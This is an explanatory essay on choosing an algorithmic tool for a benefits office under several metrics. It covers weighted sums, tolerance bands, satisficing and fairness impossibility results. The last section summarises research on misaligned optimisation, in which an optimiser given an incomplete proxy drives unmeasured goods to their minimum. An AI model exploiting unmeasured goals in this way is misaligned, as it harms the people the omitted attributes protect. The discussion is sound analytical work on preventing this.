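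A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise whatever the weights. If B's precision were 0.57, neither A nor C would beat it on all three metrics, yet no positive weights would select it. Averaging the figures for A and C, with C counted twice, gives a precision of 0.573, a gap of 3.7 points and delays of 4.7%, all better than B's. This average therefore outscores B under any positive weights, and either A or C must score at least as high as the average. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) shows the same problem on a graph of accuracy against fairness, where a weighted sum misses every compromise that lies in a dent in the curve. The paper instead uses Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores a model by its largest weighted shortfall and can select those compromises.

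### Maximising one metric within bands

The office could instead set limits on the gap and the delays, and look for the most precise tool that respects them:

maximise P(x) subject to G(x) ≤ 5 points and D(x) ≤ 5%.

This is the epsilon-constraint method, named after the symbol ε for each limit. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits it to Haimes and colleagues, who published it in 1971. A breaks both limits, so the office chooses between B and C and buys B, which is more precise. The office would still buy B if its precision were 0.57, because this method can find compromises that lie in a dent. However, the method takes more computing than a weighted sum, according to *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026).

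Under the weighted sum, higher precision could make up for A's 9-point gap, but the band excludes any system with a gap above 5 points, however precise it is. Inside the band, the office treats B's 4-point gap and C's 1-point gap as equally good, so it would choose B over C even if B were only slightly more precise. If the office cares about the difference between 4 points and 1, it needs a tighter ceiling or another rule.

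A band on a gap needs a floor as well as a ceiling if the gap can be negative. Suppose the office subtracts the southern district's false positive rate from the northern one's. A tool with a much higher false positive rate in the south might have a gap of −12 points, which would still meet a ceiling of 5. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) adds conditions to rule out solutions that are far outside the range in the opposite direction.

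Tools can also tie. If a fourth tool had B's precision and delays but a gap of 5 points, the method could return either one, although B is plainly better. The office can avoid this by comparing tied tools on the remaining metrics.

The width of the band can decide the result. If the office relaxes the delay limit to 6%, so that all three tools meet it, the choice depends on the ceiling for the gap:

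| Ceiling on the gap | Tool chosen | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points or more | A | 0.62 |
| At least 4 but under 9 points | B | 0.58 |
| At least 1 but under 4 points | C | 0.55 |
| Under 1 point | None | |

*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019), a paper on training fair classifiers, describes varying the limits in this way to map the trade-offs. Here the office would learn that raising the ceiling from 4 points to 8 brings no benefit, while lowering it from 4 to 3 reduces precision by 3 points. Officials can see these effects before they choose a limit, which partly answers Lindblom's objection that they can't weigh values in the abstract, but they still have to justify their choice.

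### A priority order with tolerances

The lexicographic method ranks the metrics by importance and compares systems on the most important one first, moving to the next only when they tie. Real scores are almost never exactly equal, so the method treats differences smaller than a tolerance, ε, as ties. Freitas thinks people find it much easier to rank goals than to give each one a numerical weight.

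Suppose the office ranks precision first and the gap second. It keeps every tool whose precision is close enough to the best one,

P(x) ≥ P_best − ε,

and then picks the one with the smallest gap. With a tolerance of 5 points, A and B remain, and B has the smaller gap. With 7 points, C also remains and wins. With anything under 4 points, only A is left.

According to Freitas, people generally set tolerances at about 1% to 5% of a metric's range, and at that size the order of priorities matters much more than the tolerance. In this example, though, the tolerance also matters, because the choice changes from A to B between 1% and 5%.

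Freitas's own version compares two models at a time, so with three models the choice can depend on the order of comparison. With a tolerance of 5 points on precision and none on the gap, B can beat A and C can beat B on the gap because each pair is within 5 points on precision, while A beats C because it is 7 points more precise. An office that compares A with B first ends up with C, while one that compares B with C first ends up with A. Measuring the tolerance from the best model avoids this cycle.

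Even then, the result depends on which other tools are for sale. Suppose a vendor adds a tool D with a precision of 0.66 and a gap of 12 points. A 5-point tolerance now excludes any tool with a precision below 0.61, so B and C drop out. The office buys A, which has a smaller gap than D. Adding D has changed the decision, even though the office doesn't buy it. The fixed ceilings of the epsilon-constraint method would have excluded both A and D, and the office would still have bought B.

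Tolerances on accuracy are useful because many models often predict almost equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) defines it as all models h whose error L(h) is at most L(h*) + ε, where h* is the most accurate model that training found. These models can treat people very differently. For example, if two tools each wrongly approve or deny 100 of 1,000 claims and share no errors, they disagree about 200 claims.

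Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that deliberately searching this set for a fair model produces a much fairer one than picking at random, both in theory and in experiments on three datasets. This matters because American discrimination law can hold a company liable for a disparity if another system would have met its business needs with less disparity. Dai and colleagues advise companies to use the largest tolerance their business can accept, because the number of available models grows very quickly with ε. Their theory counts every possible way of labelling the records, including some that no ordinary training method would find, so a real company will have fewer models to search.

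### Pass or fail

The office can also put a band on every metric, including precision, and maximise nothing. If fᵢ(x) is a tool's value on metric i, the tool passes when

lᵢ ≤ fᵢ(x) ≤ uᵢ for every i,

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the floor and the ceiling. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a licence for AI systems along these lines. An assessor would score a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. To get the licence, it would have to reach the threshold for its country and use on all five. Saparning compares this with aviation, where a mechanically sound aircraft may not fly if its documents are not in order.

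With a precision floor of 0.55 and the same ceilings as before, B and C both pass. This is enough for a regulator, who only has to decide whether an office may use a tool. The office still has to pick one, and if it picks the more precise one, it is again maximising precision within bands.

### Giving people a list

The last method removes options that nobody should want, then leaves people to choose among the rest. Tool x *dominates* tool y if x is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The method would remove a tool with a precision of 0.56, a gap of 6 points and 5% of correct claims delayed, because B has the same delays and is better on the other two metrics. Tools that no other tool dominates are called Pareto-optimal.

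A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, so the office would have to show all three to the decision-maker. Gradient Institute favours this openness, saying that nobody can calculate the correct balance and that a data scientist shouldn't settle it implicitly. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* likewise describes training a series of neural networks, from the most accurate to the fairest, from which a regulator could choose.

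*A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) compares whole sets of compromises by how close each set comes to the best achievable results, how widely it is spread and how many options it contains. The method was tried on three medical-imaging datasets. If a vendor sold an adjustable tool, the office could use this method to see whether the tool offered good compromises at small gaps or only at large ones.

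However, the list tends to grow with the number of metrics, since a tool has to at least match another on all of them to dominate it. Freitas suggests grouping the metrics and using priorities within some groups. In his cancer example, finding patients who have the disease takes priority over avoiding false alarms, because a missed patient may die. One classifier finds 61% of these patients with a precision of 0.50, and another finds 60% with a precision of 0.65. Neither dominates the other, but a tolerance of one percentage point treats them as equal on patients found, so the second wins on precision. Bands can also shorten the list. For example, the office could use its two ceilings to remove A and then ask claimants and staff to choose between B and C.

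### Why metrics end up at the edge of their bands

When an office maximises precision within bands, the other metrics tend to move towards their limits. B already delays 5% of correct claims, the most the office allows. Suppose the vendor can adjust the tool to any setting between B and A, and each extra point of gap adds 0.8 points of precision. If the only limit is a 5-point ceiling on the gap, the vendor will choose a gap of exactly 5 points, with a precision of 0.588, because any smaller gap would mean lower precision. It would choose a smaller gap only if precision peaked before the gap reached the ceiling.

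*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) treats training as a search for the best-performing classifier with a fairness score of at least τ. In one special case, any classifier that scores exactly τ is optimal.

An office that sets a ceiling of 5 points as the worst gap it could tolerate should therefore expect a gap of about 5 points as the normal result. If the tool's true gap is exactly 5 points, roughly half of all future samples will exceed the ceiling by chance. For safety-critical uses, Saparning's proposal requires the lower end of each score's confidence interval to reach the threshold. For a gap, where smaller is better, the office would check the upper end. A measured gap of 4 points, give or take 2, would then fail a 5-point ceiling.

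Training may not settle inside the limits either. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) reports an experiment on the COMPAS data that limited how much a change of gender or race could alter a classifier's output. After accuracy had settled, the classifier broke each limit but one in 30% to 45% of the training steps shown, and at least one limit in 85% of them. A developer who stopped at an arbitrary step would therefore usually have a model outside at least one of its tolerance bands. *Conservative Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (2020) tests an algorithm that aims slightly inside the limit. On income data, it reduced violations to almost zero, and the quantity being optimised followed much the same course as under a rival method.

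Dai and colleagues prove that, for large datasets and small tolerances, the average model in the Rashomon set loses as much accuracy as the tolerance allows, because there are far more ways to make many extra mistakes than to make a few. A company that allows a loss of 2 points of accuracy should be ready to lose both, even if it picks a model from the set at random, without optimising for anything else.

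### When enough precision is enough

Ceilings on the gap and the delays limit an optimiser, but within those limits it still maximises precision, because more precision always counts as better. The office can change this by deciding how much precision is enough.

The social scientist Herbert Simon called this approach satisficing, a word he coined in 1956 according to *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions* (2026). He had set out the idea a year earlier in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. The paper describes someone who is selling a house and regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, and if offers arrive one at a time, the seller takes the first that is high enough. With several goals, Simon sets a minimum kᵢ for each and calls an outcome satisfactory if its value Vᵢ on every goal i is at least kᵢ. He meant this mainly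 as a realistic account of how people choose when they can't compare every option.

Suppose the office decides that a precision of 0.55 is enough and keeps its two ceilings. B's extra precision no longer counts in its favour, so the office can choose by the gap and buy C. It bought B when it was maximising precision under the same ceilings.

Satisficing makes the office indifferent to further gains but doesn't forbid them, just as Simon's seller has no reason to turn down $25,000. A hard ceiling on precision would go further and exclude a tool for scoring too well. A very high score can be a warning. If every other tool reaches about 0.6 and a new one reaches 0.95, its training data may include a letter that the office sends only after an investigator has found an overpayment. The tool would then be useless for new claims, which have no such letter yet, and a ceiling would at least make somebody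 check.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, work out a version for software that takes a series of actions. The user specifies a set of acceptable totals, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. If the set is 𝓔 and τ is the list of totals that the software ends up with, its task is to ensure that

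E[τ] ∈ 𝓔,

where E[τ] is the average over everything that might happen by chance. At each step, the algorithm picks one candidate action freely. It then mixes in other actions, with probabilities that keep the expected totals inside the set.

Since the algorithm maximises none of the user's metrics, it can take other considerations into account, such as avoiding side effects. Dima and colleagues argue that even a random choice among adequate actions adds some safety, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. They also explain that a range from a minimum to the highest possible value still permits maximisation, so the upper limit must be lower to prevent it.

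Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall within the set whenever that is possible, provided the software knows the probability of each consequence of its actions. But actual results can vary widely around an expected total. An office that delays 1% of correct claims one month and 9% the next meets a 5% ceiling on average. They suggest favouring actions that keep this variation small.

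Of every 1,000 claims that A flags, 380 are correct, compared with 450 for C, so choosing A means 70 more mistaken investigations per 1,000 flags. The office should stop counting gains in precision only if it thinks the smaller gap and fewer delays justify those extra investigations, or if it doubts that the measured gains are real.

### When no tool satisfies every band

Suppose the office wants a precision of at least 0.60 and keeps its ceilings of 5 points and 5%. None of the three systems qualifies, because A fails on the gap and the delays, and B and C fail on precision. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), which applies these methods to scheduling power plants, warns that limits are harder to choose with more goals, and that badly chosen ones leave no solution. No realistic tool can meet some combinations of fairness limits, so the office should check whether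 its own limits are achievable before blaming the vendors.

Simon writes that when nothing is satisfactory, people either lower their standards or look for more options. When he gave students and friends a problem with a risky choice, they were so reluctant to accept the options on offer that they tried to invent new ones. The office should also look for more options before it lowers its standards. It could ask for other models, collect better data or hire more staff so that investigations delay fewer payments. Lowering the standards is quicker, but if the office does it whenever a tool fails, the bands will end up matching whatever the vendors sell.

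If the office has to choose from the three tools anyway, it can look for the one that misses by the least. Goal programming does this by minimising

Σ wⱼ(δⱼ⁺ + δⱼ⁻)/bⱼ,

where bⱼ is the target for metric j, wⱼ is its weight, and δⱼ⁺ and δⱼ⁻ measure how far a tool is above or below the target. This is the form given in *Shared value economics* (2020). With equal weights of 1, A scores 1.03, B 0.23 and C 1.08, so B wins. C comes last partly because the formula penalises it for having a gap of 1 point when the target was 5. The office should count only misses in the harmful direction, which gives 1.00 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.08 for C.

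The office still chooses B, but it is using weights again, so a large enough gain on one metric can now make up for breaking the limit on another. It should therefore decide beforehand which limits can be relaxed. For example, it might accept a precision of 0.58 instead of 0.60 but still refuse any gap above 5 points.

The office can also buy nothing. Saparning's scheme allows refusal or approval with conditions, such as a compulsory human veto. But without a new tool, investigators will keep selecting claims as they do now. The office should measure that procedure against the same bands, because the procedure may fall further outside them than B does.

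## Can conflicting fairness metrics all be met within a tolerance?

Fairness metrics are the most closely studied case of limits that cannot all be met. If two groups have different base rates, no realistic tool has the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for both. A tolerance band allows some difference between the groups, which often makes the combination possible in theory, but it is harder to say whether anyone can build such a tool.

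### Why exact equality fails

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the three metrics to the base rate. Take a group with N claims, of which a share p is overpaid, and write PPV for precision, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The equation follows from the two-by-two table in three steps:

1. The tool finds a share 1 − FNR of the pN overpaid claims, so it flags (1 − FNR)pN of them.
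2. For every overpaid claim it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV correct ones. At a precision of 70%, that is 30/70, or about 0.43.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms. Dividing by the (1 − p)N correct claims gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose the benefits office runs its tool only on claims that a clerk has found odd, 1,000 in each of two districts. In the north, 40% of these claims are overpaid, and in the south, 50%. The tool has a precision of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both districts. In the north, it flags 280 overpaid claims and 120 of the 600 correct ones, a false positive rate of 20%. In the south, it flags 350 overpaid claims and 150 of the 500 correct ones, a false positive rate of 30%.

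The term p/(1 − p) is the odds that a claim is overpaid, 0.67 in the north and 1 in the south. If precision and the false negative rate are equal, the false positive rates must differ by the same factor as the odds, here 1.5. (In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, which gives a factor of 1.6.)

As Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) explain in *The Pokémon Theorem*, all three metrics can still be equal if the tool never raises a false alarm or never finds a true case. A tool that flagged only people who had admitted a mistake would have a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both districts. If half of the overpaid claimants in each district admitted their mistakes, the false negative rates would match too, but few offices can rely on claimants to do this.

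Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that in both the north and the south, 30% of claims with a score of 0.3 are overpaid. Overpaid claims must have the same average score in both groups, and so must correct claims. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

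The proof comes down to two equations. Let x be the average score of correct claims and y the average score of overpaid ones. Calibration makes the scores in a district add up to its number of overpaid claims, because 100 claims with a score of 0.3 add 30 to the total and include 30 overpaid claims. For the two districts this means

600x + 400y = 400 (north),

500x + 500y = 500 (south).

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every correct claim scores 0 and every overpaid claim scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions. One of them gives every claim the same score, which meets all three conditions but can't distinguish correct claims from overpaid ones.

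The theorem covers any way of producing scores, including an official's judgement, and it holds even if a tool calculates the exact risk of every type of claim. Better software therefore can't remove the conflict unless the data allow perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly meet the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. An office can't tell from this how far base rates could differ, or how imperfect prediction could be, within a tolerance band of 5 points.

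### What a five-point band allows

Suppose the office allows a gap of 5 percentage points between the districts on each of the three metrics. The tool fails, because its false positive rates are 10 points apart. The simplest remedy is to demand a higher score before flagging a southern claim. The office then flags fewer claims there, and its precision and its false negative rate both rise:

| | North | South, before | South, after |
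|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims flagged | 280 | 350 | 325 |
| Correct claims flagged | 120 | 150 | 108 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% | 21.7% |

All three gaps are now within tolerance. The office allows the largest permitted gaps in precision and the false negative rate, and both changes lower the southern false positive rate. It misses 25 more overpayments but investigates 42 fewer people with correct claims. A southern claim can also go uninvestigated with a score that would lead to an investigation in the north, and northern claimants may well consider that unfair.

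If the base rates are 30% and 50%, the same adjustment isn't enough. The false positive rates are 12.9% in the north and 21.7% in the south, a gap of 8.8 points. Southern precision and the southern false negative rate are already at the edges of their bands, so the office can't lower the southern false positive rate further while northern precision stays at 70% and the northern false negative rate at 30%. A more precise tool would solve the problem. With a precision of 90% in the north and 95% in the south, and unchanged false negative rates, the false positive rates would be 3.3% and 3.4%.

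Flagging very few people is another, less attractive way to close the gap. Suppose the tool has a precision of 70% in both districts but finds only 20% of the overpaid claims in each. Its false positive rates are 3.7% in the north and 8.6% in the south, a gap just inside the band. Yet a southerner with a correct claim is still 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a northerner. The ratio would be the same if the tool found 70% of overpaid claims in each district.

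The office therefore has to decide whether to limit the difference or the ratio. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives every flagged defendant the longer of two sentences. Among people who don't reoffend, the gap between two groups' average sentences is then the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. Similarly, if a flag delays payment by six weeks, a 5-point gap makes southerners with correct claims wait about two days longer on average. A ceiling on the difference limits this extra average wait, while a ceiling on the ratio limits how many times likelier one group is to be wrongly flagged.

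If the metrics still can't all stay within their bands, the office must widen one of the bands. If it widens the band on false positives for convenience, it relaxes a limit that, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), may matter more to applicants than to the decision-maker.

### How much room is there in general?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Possibility of Fairness* that people who build these systems rarely insist on exact equality and may accept gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 points. They use the term *fairness region* for all the combinations of metric values that keep every gap within the tolerance.

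They first calculate its size for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy. If the two error rates are the same in both districts, accuracy differs between the districts by the base-rate gap, d, times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. With a tolerance γ on each metric, the office can accept an accuracy gap of γ and offset another γ by adjusting the error rates. The two error rates can therefore be up to 2γ/d apart. On a square chart with one error rate on each axis, the permitted combinations form a diagonal strip, which covers a share

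4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

of the square. For base-rate gaps of 10 and 20 points, the formula gives:

| Tolerance | Base-rate gap of 10 points | Base-rate gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36% | 19% |
| 2 points | 64% | 36% |
| 5 points | 100% | 75% |
| 10 points | 0% | 100% |

The 0% figure can't be right, because widening the tolerance band can't leave less room. The formula makes sense only for tolerances up to half the base-rate gap, at which point the strip fills the square.

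These percentages don't measure the chance of finding a good tool. Flipping a coin for each claim, for example, makes both error rates 50%, which is in the middle of the strip. Accuracy is also easier to reconcile with the error rates than precision is. A tool with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both districts has an accuracy of 80% in both, whatever the base rates, so all three metrics can be exactly equal across the districts without perfect prediction.

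Bell and colleagues found no such formula for precision, so they used a program to list the combinations of whole percentages for the three metrics in two groups that satisfied Chouldechova's equation. The base rates ranged from 1% to 99%. With no tolerance there were 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 points there were 199,314. Some of the increase arose because wider bands admit more combinations even when the base rates are equal, but many of the new combinations were for groups with different base rates. At a tolerance of 5 points, they describe the region of valid combinations as quite dense for base-rate gaps below 20 points, and they say that gaps of 10 to 15 points are common.

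The program found the most combinations for base rates near 50%. For example, it found more for base rates of 40% and 50% than for 10% and 20%, although the gap is 10 points in both cases, because the odds differ by a factor of 1.5 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. It also found more combinations for more precise tools. At a tolerance of 5 points, there were 7,554 combinations with a precision below 25% and 10,007 with a precision of 75% or more.

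### Fair selections in real data

Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections in five datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and an American census survey. The datasets provided 16 prediction tasks and 32 pairings of a task with a sensitive attribute such as sex or race.

For each combination, a program tried to select the list of people with the highest precision, capped at 70% to represent an imperfect classifier. Each group's precision and error rates had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. Bell and colleagues chose ratios because a band in percentage points would accept a false positive rate of 0.2% for one group and 4% for another, a twentyfold difference. They varied the length of the list, since a school or a bank can often accept only a fixed number of people, and recorded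 the lengths at which the limits did not reduce precision.

In 15 of the 32 combinations, the program succeeded at every length. In 14 it succeeded at some lengths, and in three at none.

| Task and groups | Base rates | Lengths that worked (share of all records) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths exam, rural and urban | 39.9% and 28.1% | 5–90% |
| Travel time, by race | 48.5% to 69.2% | 5–55% |
| Income, by race | 25.3% to 44.9% | 5–50% |
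| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4.3% and 10.7% | None |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27.0% and 8.6% | None |
| Loan default, by education | 10.5% to 25.4% | None |

The odds differed by a factor of 2.7 to 3.9 in the three tasks that failed, and by 2.4 in the travel-time task, which often succeeded. The size of the gap doesn't explain the failures, because it was only 6.4 points in the Ukrainian exam, which failed, and 20.6 in the travel-time task. When Bell and colleagues raised the cap on precision to 85%, the German exam had solutions for short lists, but the other two tasks still failed.

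Short lists worked more often than long ones. Bell and colleagues explain that a calibrated tool becomes more precise when it selects only the highest scores, and that greater precision leaves more room to meet the metrics together. That is plausible for a real tool, but it can't explain this experiment, because the cap was the same at every list length. A likelier reason is that a ratio limit on the false negative rate hardly constrains short lists. A tool that finds 25% of overpaid claims in one district and 10% in another has false negative rates of 75% and 90%. Their ratio is 1.2, so the tool passes, even though it finds 2.5 times the share of overpaid claims in the first district. An office that can investigate only a few claims should set its band on the share of overpaid claims found.

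Some of the successes are also of little use. In the diabetes data, 90.1% of women and 44.8% of men had the outcome, and the program found fair lists covering 5% to 10% of the records. But with precision capped at 70%, the women on these lists were less likely to have the outcome than a woman picked at random.

Intersecting groups, such as Black women or White men, make the problem harder in theory. A group's base rate lies between those of its subgroups, so splitting groups can widen the largest gap in base rates but never narrow it. In the income task, splitting the racial groups by sex widened the gap from 19.6 to 29.6 points, and the longest list that worked fell from 50% of the records to 35%. In the travel-time task, the gap also widened, but the longest list grew from 55% to 80%. Finer groups shouldn't make the task that much easier, so the reported lengths are probably rough.

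### From a fair selection to a trained model

The main weakness of the experiment is that the program had access to the outcomes. If a list has too many false alarms from the south, the program can replace a correct southern claim with a correct northern one, because it has data on which claims are correct. The benefits office has to decide whom to investigate before it has this information. Bell and colleagues argue that if a fair selection exists, a model that makes it exists too, and they mention a function that looks up each person's place in the data. Such a function only stores the answers for people already in the data, so it can't be used to assess a new claim.

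Where the program found no list, no model could have met the same limits at that precision on those records. A list that does meet them shows that the limits are compatible on those records, but the office still doesn't know whether a model could learn to make such a selection from income, rent and the number of employers. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model, though they know of at least one attempt to train classifiers for all three metrics, by Brian Hsu and colleagues in 2022.

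Trained models have succeeded at the easier task of satisfying one fairness metric. Bell and colleagues describe a 2021 study of four public-policy problems, in which Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani found models that were fair with respect to the false negative rate and no less precise. Rodolfa and colleagues suggested that any loss of precision was negligible because places were limited, so only the top of each ranking counted.

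This is better evidence than a selection made with known outcomes, because these models had to predict the outcomes. But the method, as Bell and colleagues summarise it, equalised only one fairness metric across groups while keeping overall precision high. Chouldechova's equation permits this at any base rates, since the groups can still differ in precision or in false positive rates. The study is a good reason to doubt that fairness requires a large loss of precision, but it doesn't show that a trained model can keep all three gaps within 5 points.

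### How the conflict shrinks with the tolerance

Searching for a suitable model is pointless if the bands conflict too strongly. Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem concerns finite checklists of fairness criteria, but they also calculate how the conflicts ease when the criteria need only hold approximately. They use calibration instead of precision, so their bounds extend Kleinberg and colleagues' result.

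Call the distance between a claim's score and the truth its error. An overpaid claim with a score of 0.8 has an error of 0.2, and so does a correct claim with a score of 0.2. Let d be the base-rate gap, and let t be the largest gap the office allows between the districts' average scores, among overpaid claims and among correct ones. A calibrated score can meet these limits only if, in each district,

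average error ≤ t/d.

If the office also lets each district's average score differ from its base rate by up to τ, the limit becomes (t + 2τ)/d.

With base rates 10 points apart and t at 5 points, the average error may be as high as 0.5. No calibrated score has a larger error than that, so the bound excludes nothing. With base rates 20 points apart, the limit is 0.25, roughly the error of a calibrated tool that scores every claim either 0.15 or 0.85. Few tools give scores that extreme. If the office then tightens t to 1 point, the limit falls to 0.05, which is close to perfect prediction. Halving t always halves the limit. A tool below the limit may still miss the bands, but an office can use the bound to reject hopeless combinations before it pays anyone to train a model.

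If the office limits the gap in selection rates to s and the gap in each error rate to e, the share of overpaid claims that the tool flags can exceed the share of correct claims that it flags by at most (s + e)/d. With base rates of 30% and 50% and both limits at 5 points, this maximum is 50 percentage points. A tool reaches it by flagging 70% of overpaid and 20% of correct claims in the north, and 65% and 15% in the south. It then selects 35% of northern claims and 40% of southern ones, so it meets every limit. If both limits were zero, the tool would have to flag overpaid and correct claims equally often, which is no better than selecting claims at random.

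More accuracy doesn't help with a third pair of criteria. Suppose the office wants the districts' average scores to be within 5 points of each other and each average to be within 5 points of the district's base rate. Both criteria can be met only if the base rates differ by at most 15 points. With base rates of 30% and 50%, even a perfect tool fails, because its average scores are 0.3 and 0.5, which are 20 points apart. The office has to widen a tolerance band or drop a criterion.

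These calculations depend on the recorded base rates. If investigators have searched southern claims more thoroughly, the recorded gap may be wider than the real one, and part of the conflict between the metrics comes from the office's records. Checking a random sample of claims from each district can reveal this.

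## Can an optimiser still exploit what the metrics leave out?

A tool can stay inside every tolerance band and still do harm, because the bands only cover what somebody measures. Suppose the benefits office limits false alarms and delays but has no metric for how clearly its letters explain a decision. The vendor could save money on the letters, spend it on more precise flags and pass every check. How serious this is depends on how much an optimiser can gain by neglecting what isn't measured.

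### Limited resources and an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a world with L attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. People can describe only J of the L attributes to the optimiser, which raises a score that depends on those J alone.

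One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and the space on the page. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score. As the optimiser raises the score, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Total value eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the score includes.

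A simplified variant, set in the benefits office, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The office has 100 hours of staff time a week and values four things: finding overpayments, paying promptly, writing clear letters and helping people by telephone. Raising any of these to level s takes s² hours, so level 5 takes 25 hours and level 10 takes all 100. No level can go below zero, and total value is the sum of the four levels. If the optimiser gives every measured attribute the same weight, it ends up here:

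| Attributes measured | Level of each measured attribute | Level of each other attribute | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | none left | 20 |

Each extra metric reduces the loss. The zeros follow from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1. If a higher level of any measured attribute always gives a higher score, and the optimiser eventually settles on one state, every unmeasured attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If the letters were still above zero, the optimiser could raise its score by moving some time from letters to overpayments, so it would not have settled.

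Optimisation can do a lot of good before it reaches that point. Suppose the office starts at level 3 on everything, which takes 36 hours and gives a total of 12, and the score contains only overpayments and prompt payment. If the optimiser uses the 64 idle hours first, both measured attributes rise to 6.4 and the total reaches 18.8. When it then takes the time from letters and telephone help, the measured attributes gain another 0.67 each, the other two lose 3 each, and the total falls to 14.1. The score rises throughout, so a manager who watches only the score won't notice when the total starts to fall.

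### How large can the loss be?

In the office, the loss is limited because no level can go below zero. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of total value, however low, the affordable states that reach it must form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is unaffordable or below that level. If the condition holds and an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough, an optimiser with an incomplete score will eventually push total value below any given level. If the condition fails, an optimiser can raise at least one incomplete score as far as possible while total value keeps returning to some fixed level.

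Apart from some technical requirements, the condition holds as long as each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that further increases add less and less value for the resources they use.

An example from *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) can show what happens without a lower limit. People value happiness, x, and beauty, y, and total value is x + y. Limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. An optimiser that maximises only happiness raises x to 4.25 and lowers y to 0. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise by only 0.07, to 4.32, and the total would drop from 4.25 to −5.7. With no lower limit at all, reducing beauty further would always add a little happiness, so the total would keep falling.

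Neth uses the example to criticise Theorem 2. With the lower limits in place, someone who starts with 2 of each attribute has a total of 4 and ends with 4.25, so optimising even this crude proxy makes things better. The theorem also excludes any way of valuing the world that has a worst possible level, although proxies can fail there too. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If this condition holds and the optimiser settles on a final state, Theorem 1 implies that people will end up worse off than they started.

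This condition is easy to check in the benefits office. With one attribute at zero, the highest possible total is 17.3. An office that starts at 4.5 on all four attributes has a total of 18, so optimising leaves it worse off if its metrics omit even one of them. An office that starts with a total of 12 gains from optimising any two. An incomplete list of metrics is therefore more dangerous to an office that already works well.

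### What floors and ceilings can protect

Suppose the office starts from the best allocation, with every attribute at 5, and measures only overpayments and prompt payment. Without bands, the optimiser raises both to 7.07, and the total falls from 20 to 14.1. Floors on the two measured attributes can't prevent this, because both rise.

A ceiling of 5 on each can. Theorem 1 assumes that more of a measured attribute always improves the score, and above the ceiling this is no longer true. The optimiser has nothing to gain by taking time from letters or the telephone, although nothing forbids it. (This is satisficing applied to the measured attributes.)

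The protection depends on an optimiser that lowers an unmeasured attribute only as far as its score requires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume such an *efficient* optimiser in their more hopeful results. They also show that if an optimiser may destroy a large amount of an unmeasured attribute for a negligible gain, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. A vendor that closes the telephone line to save money is pursuing a goal of its own, and ceilings on overpayments and prompt payment do not prevent this.

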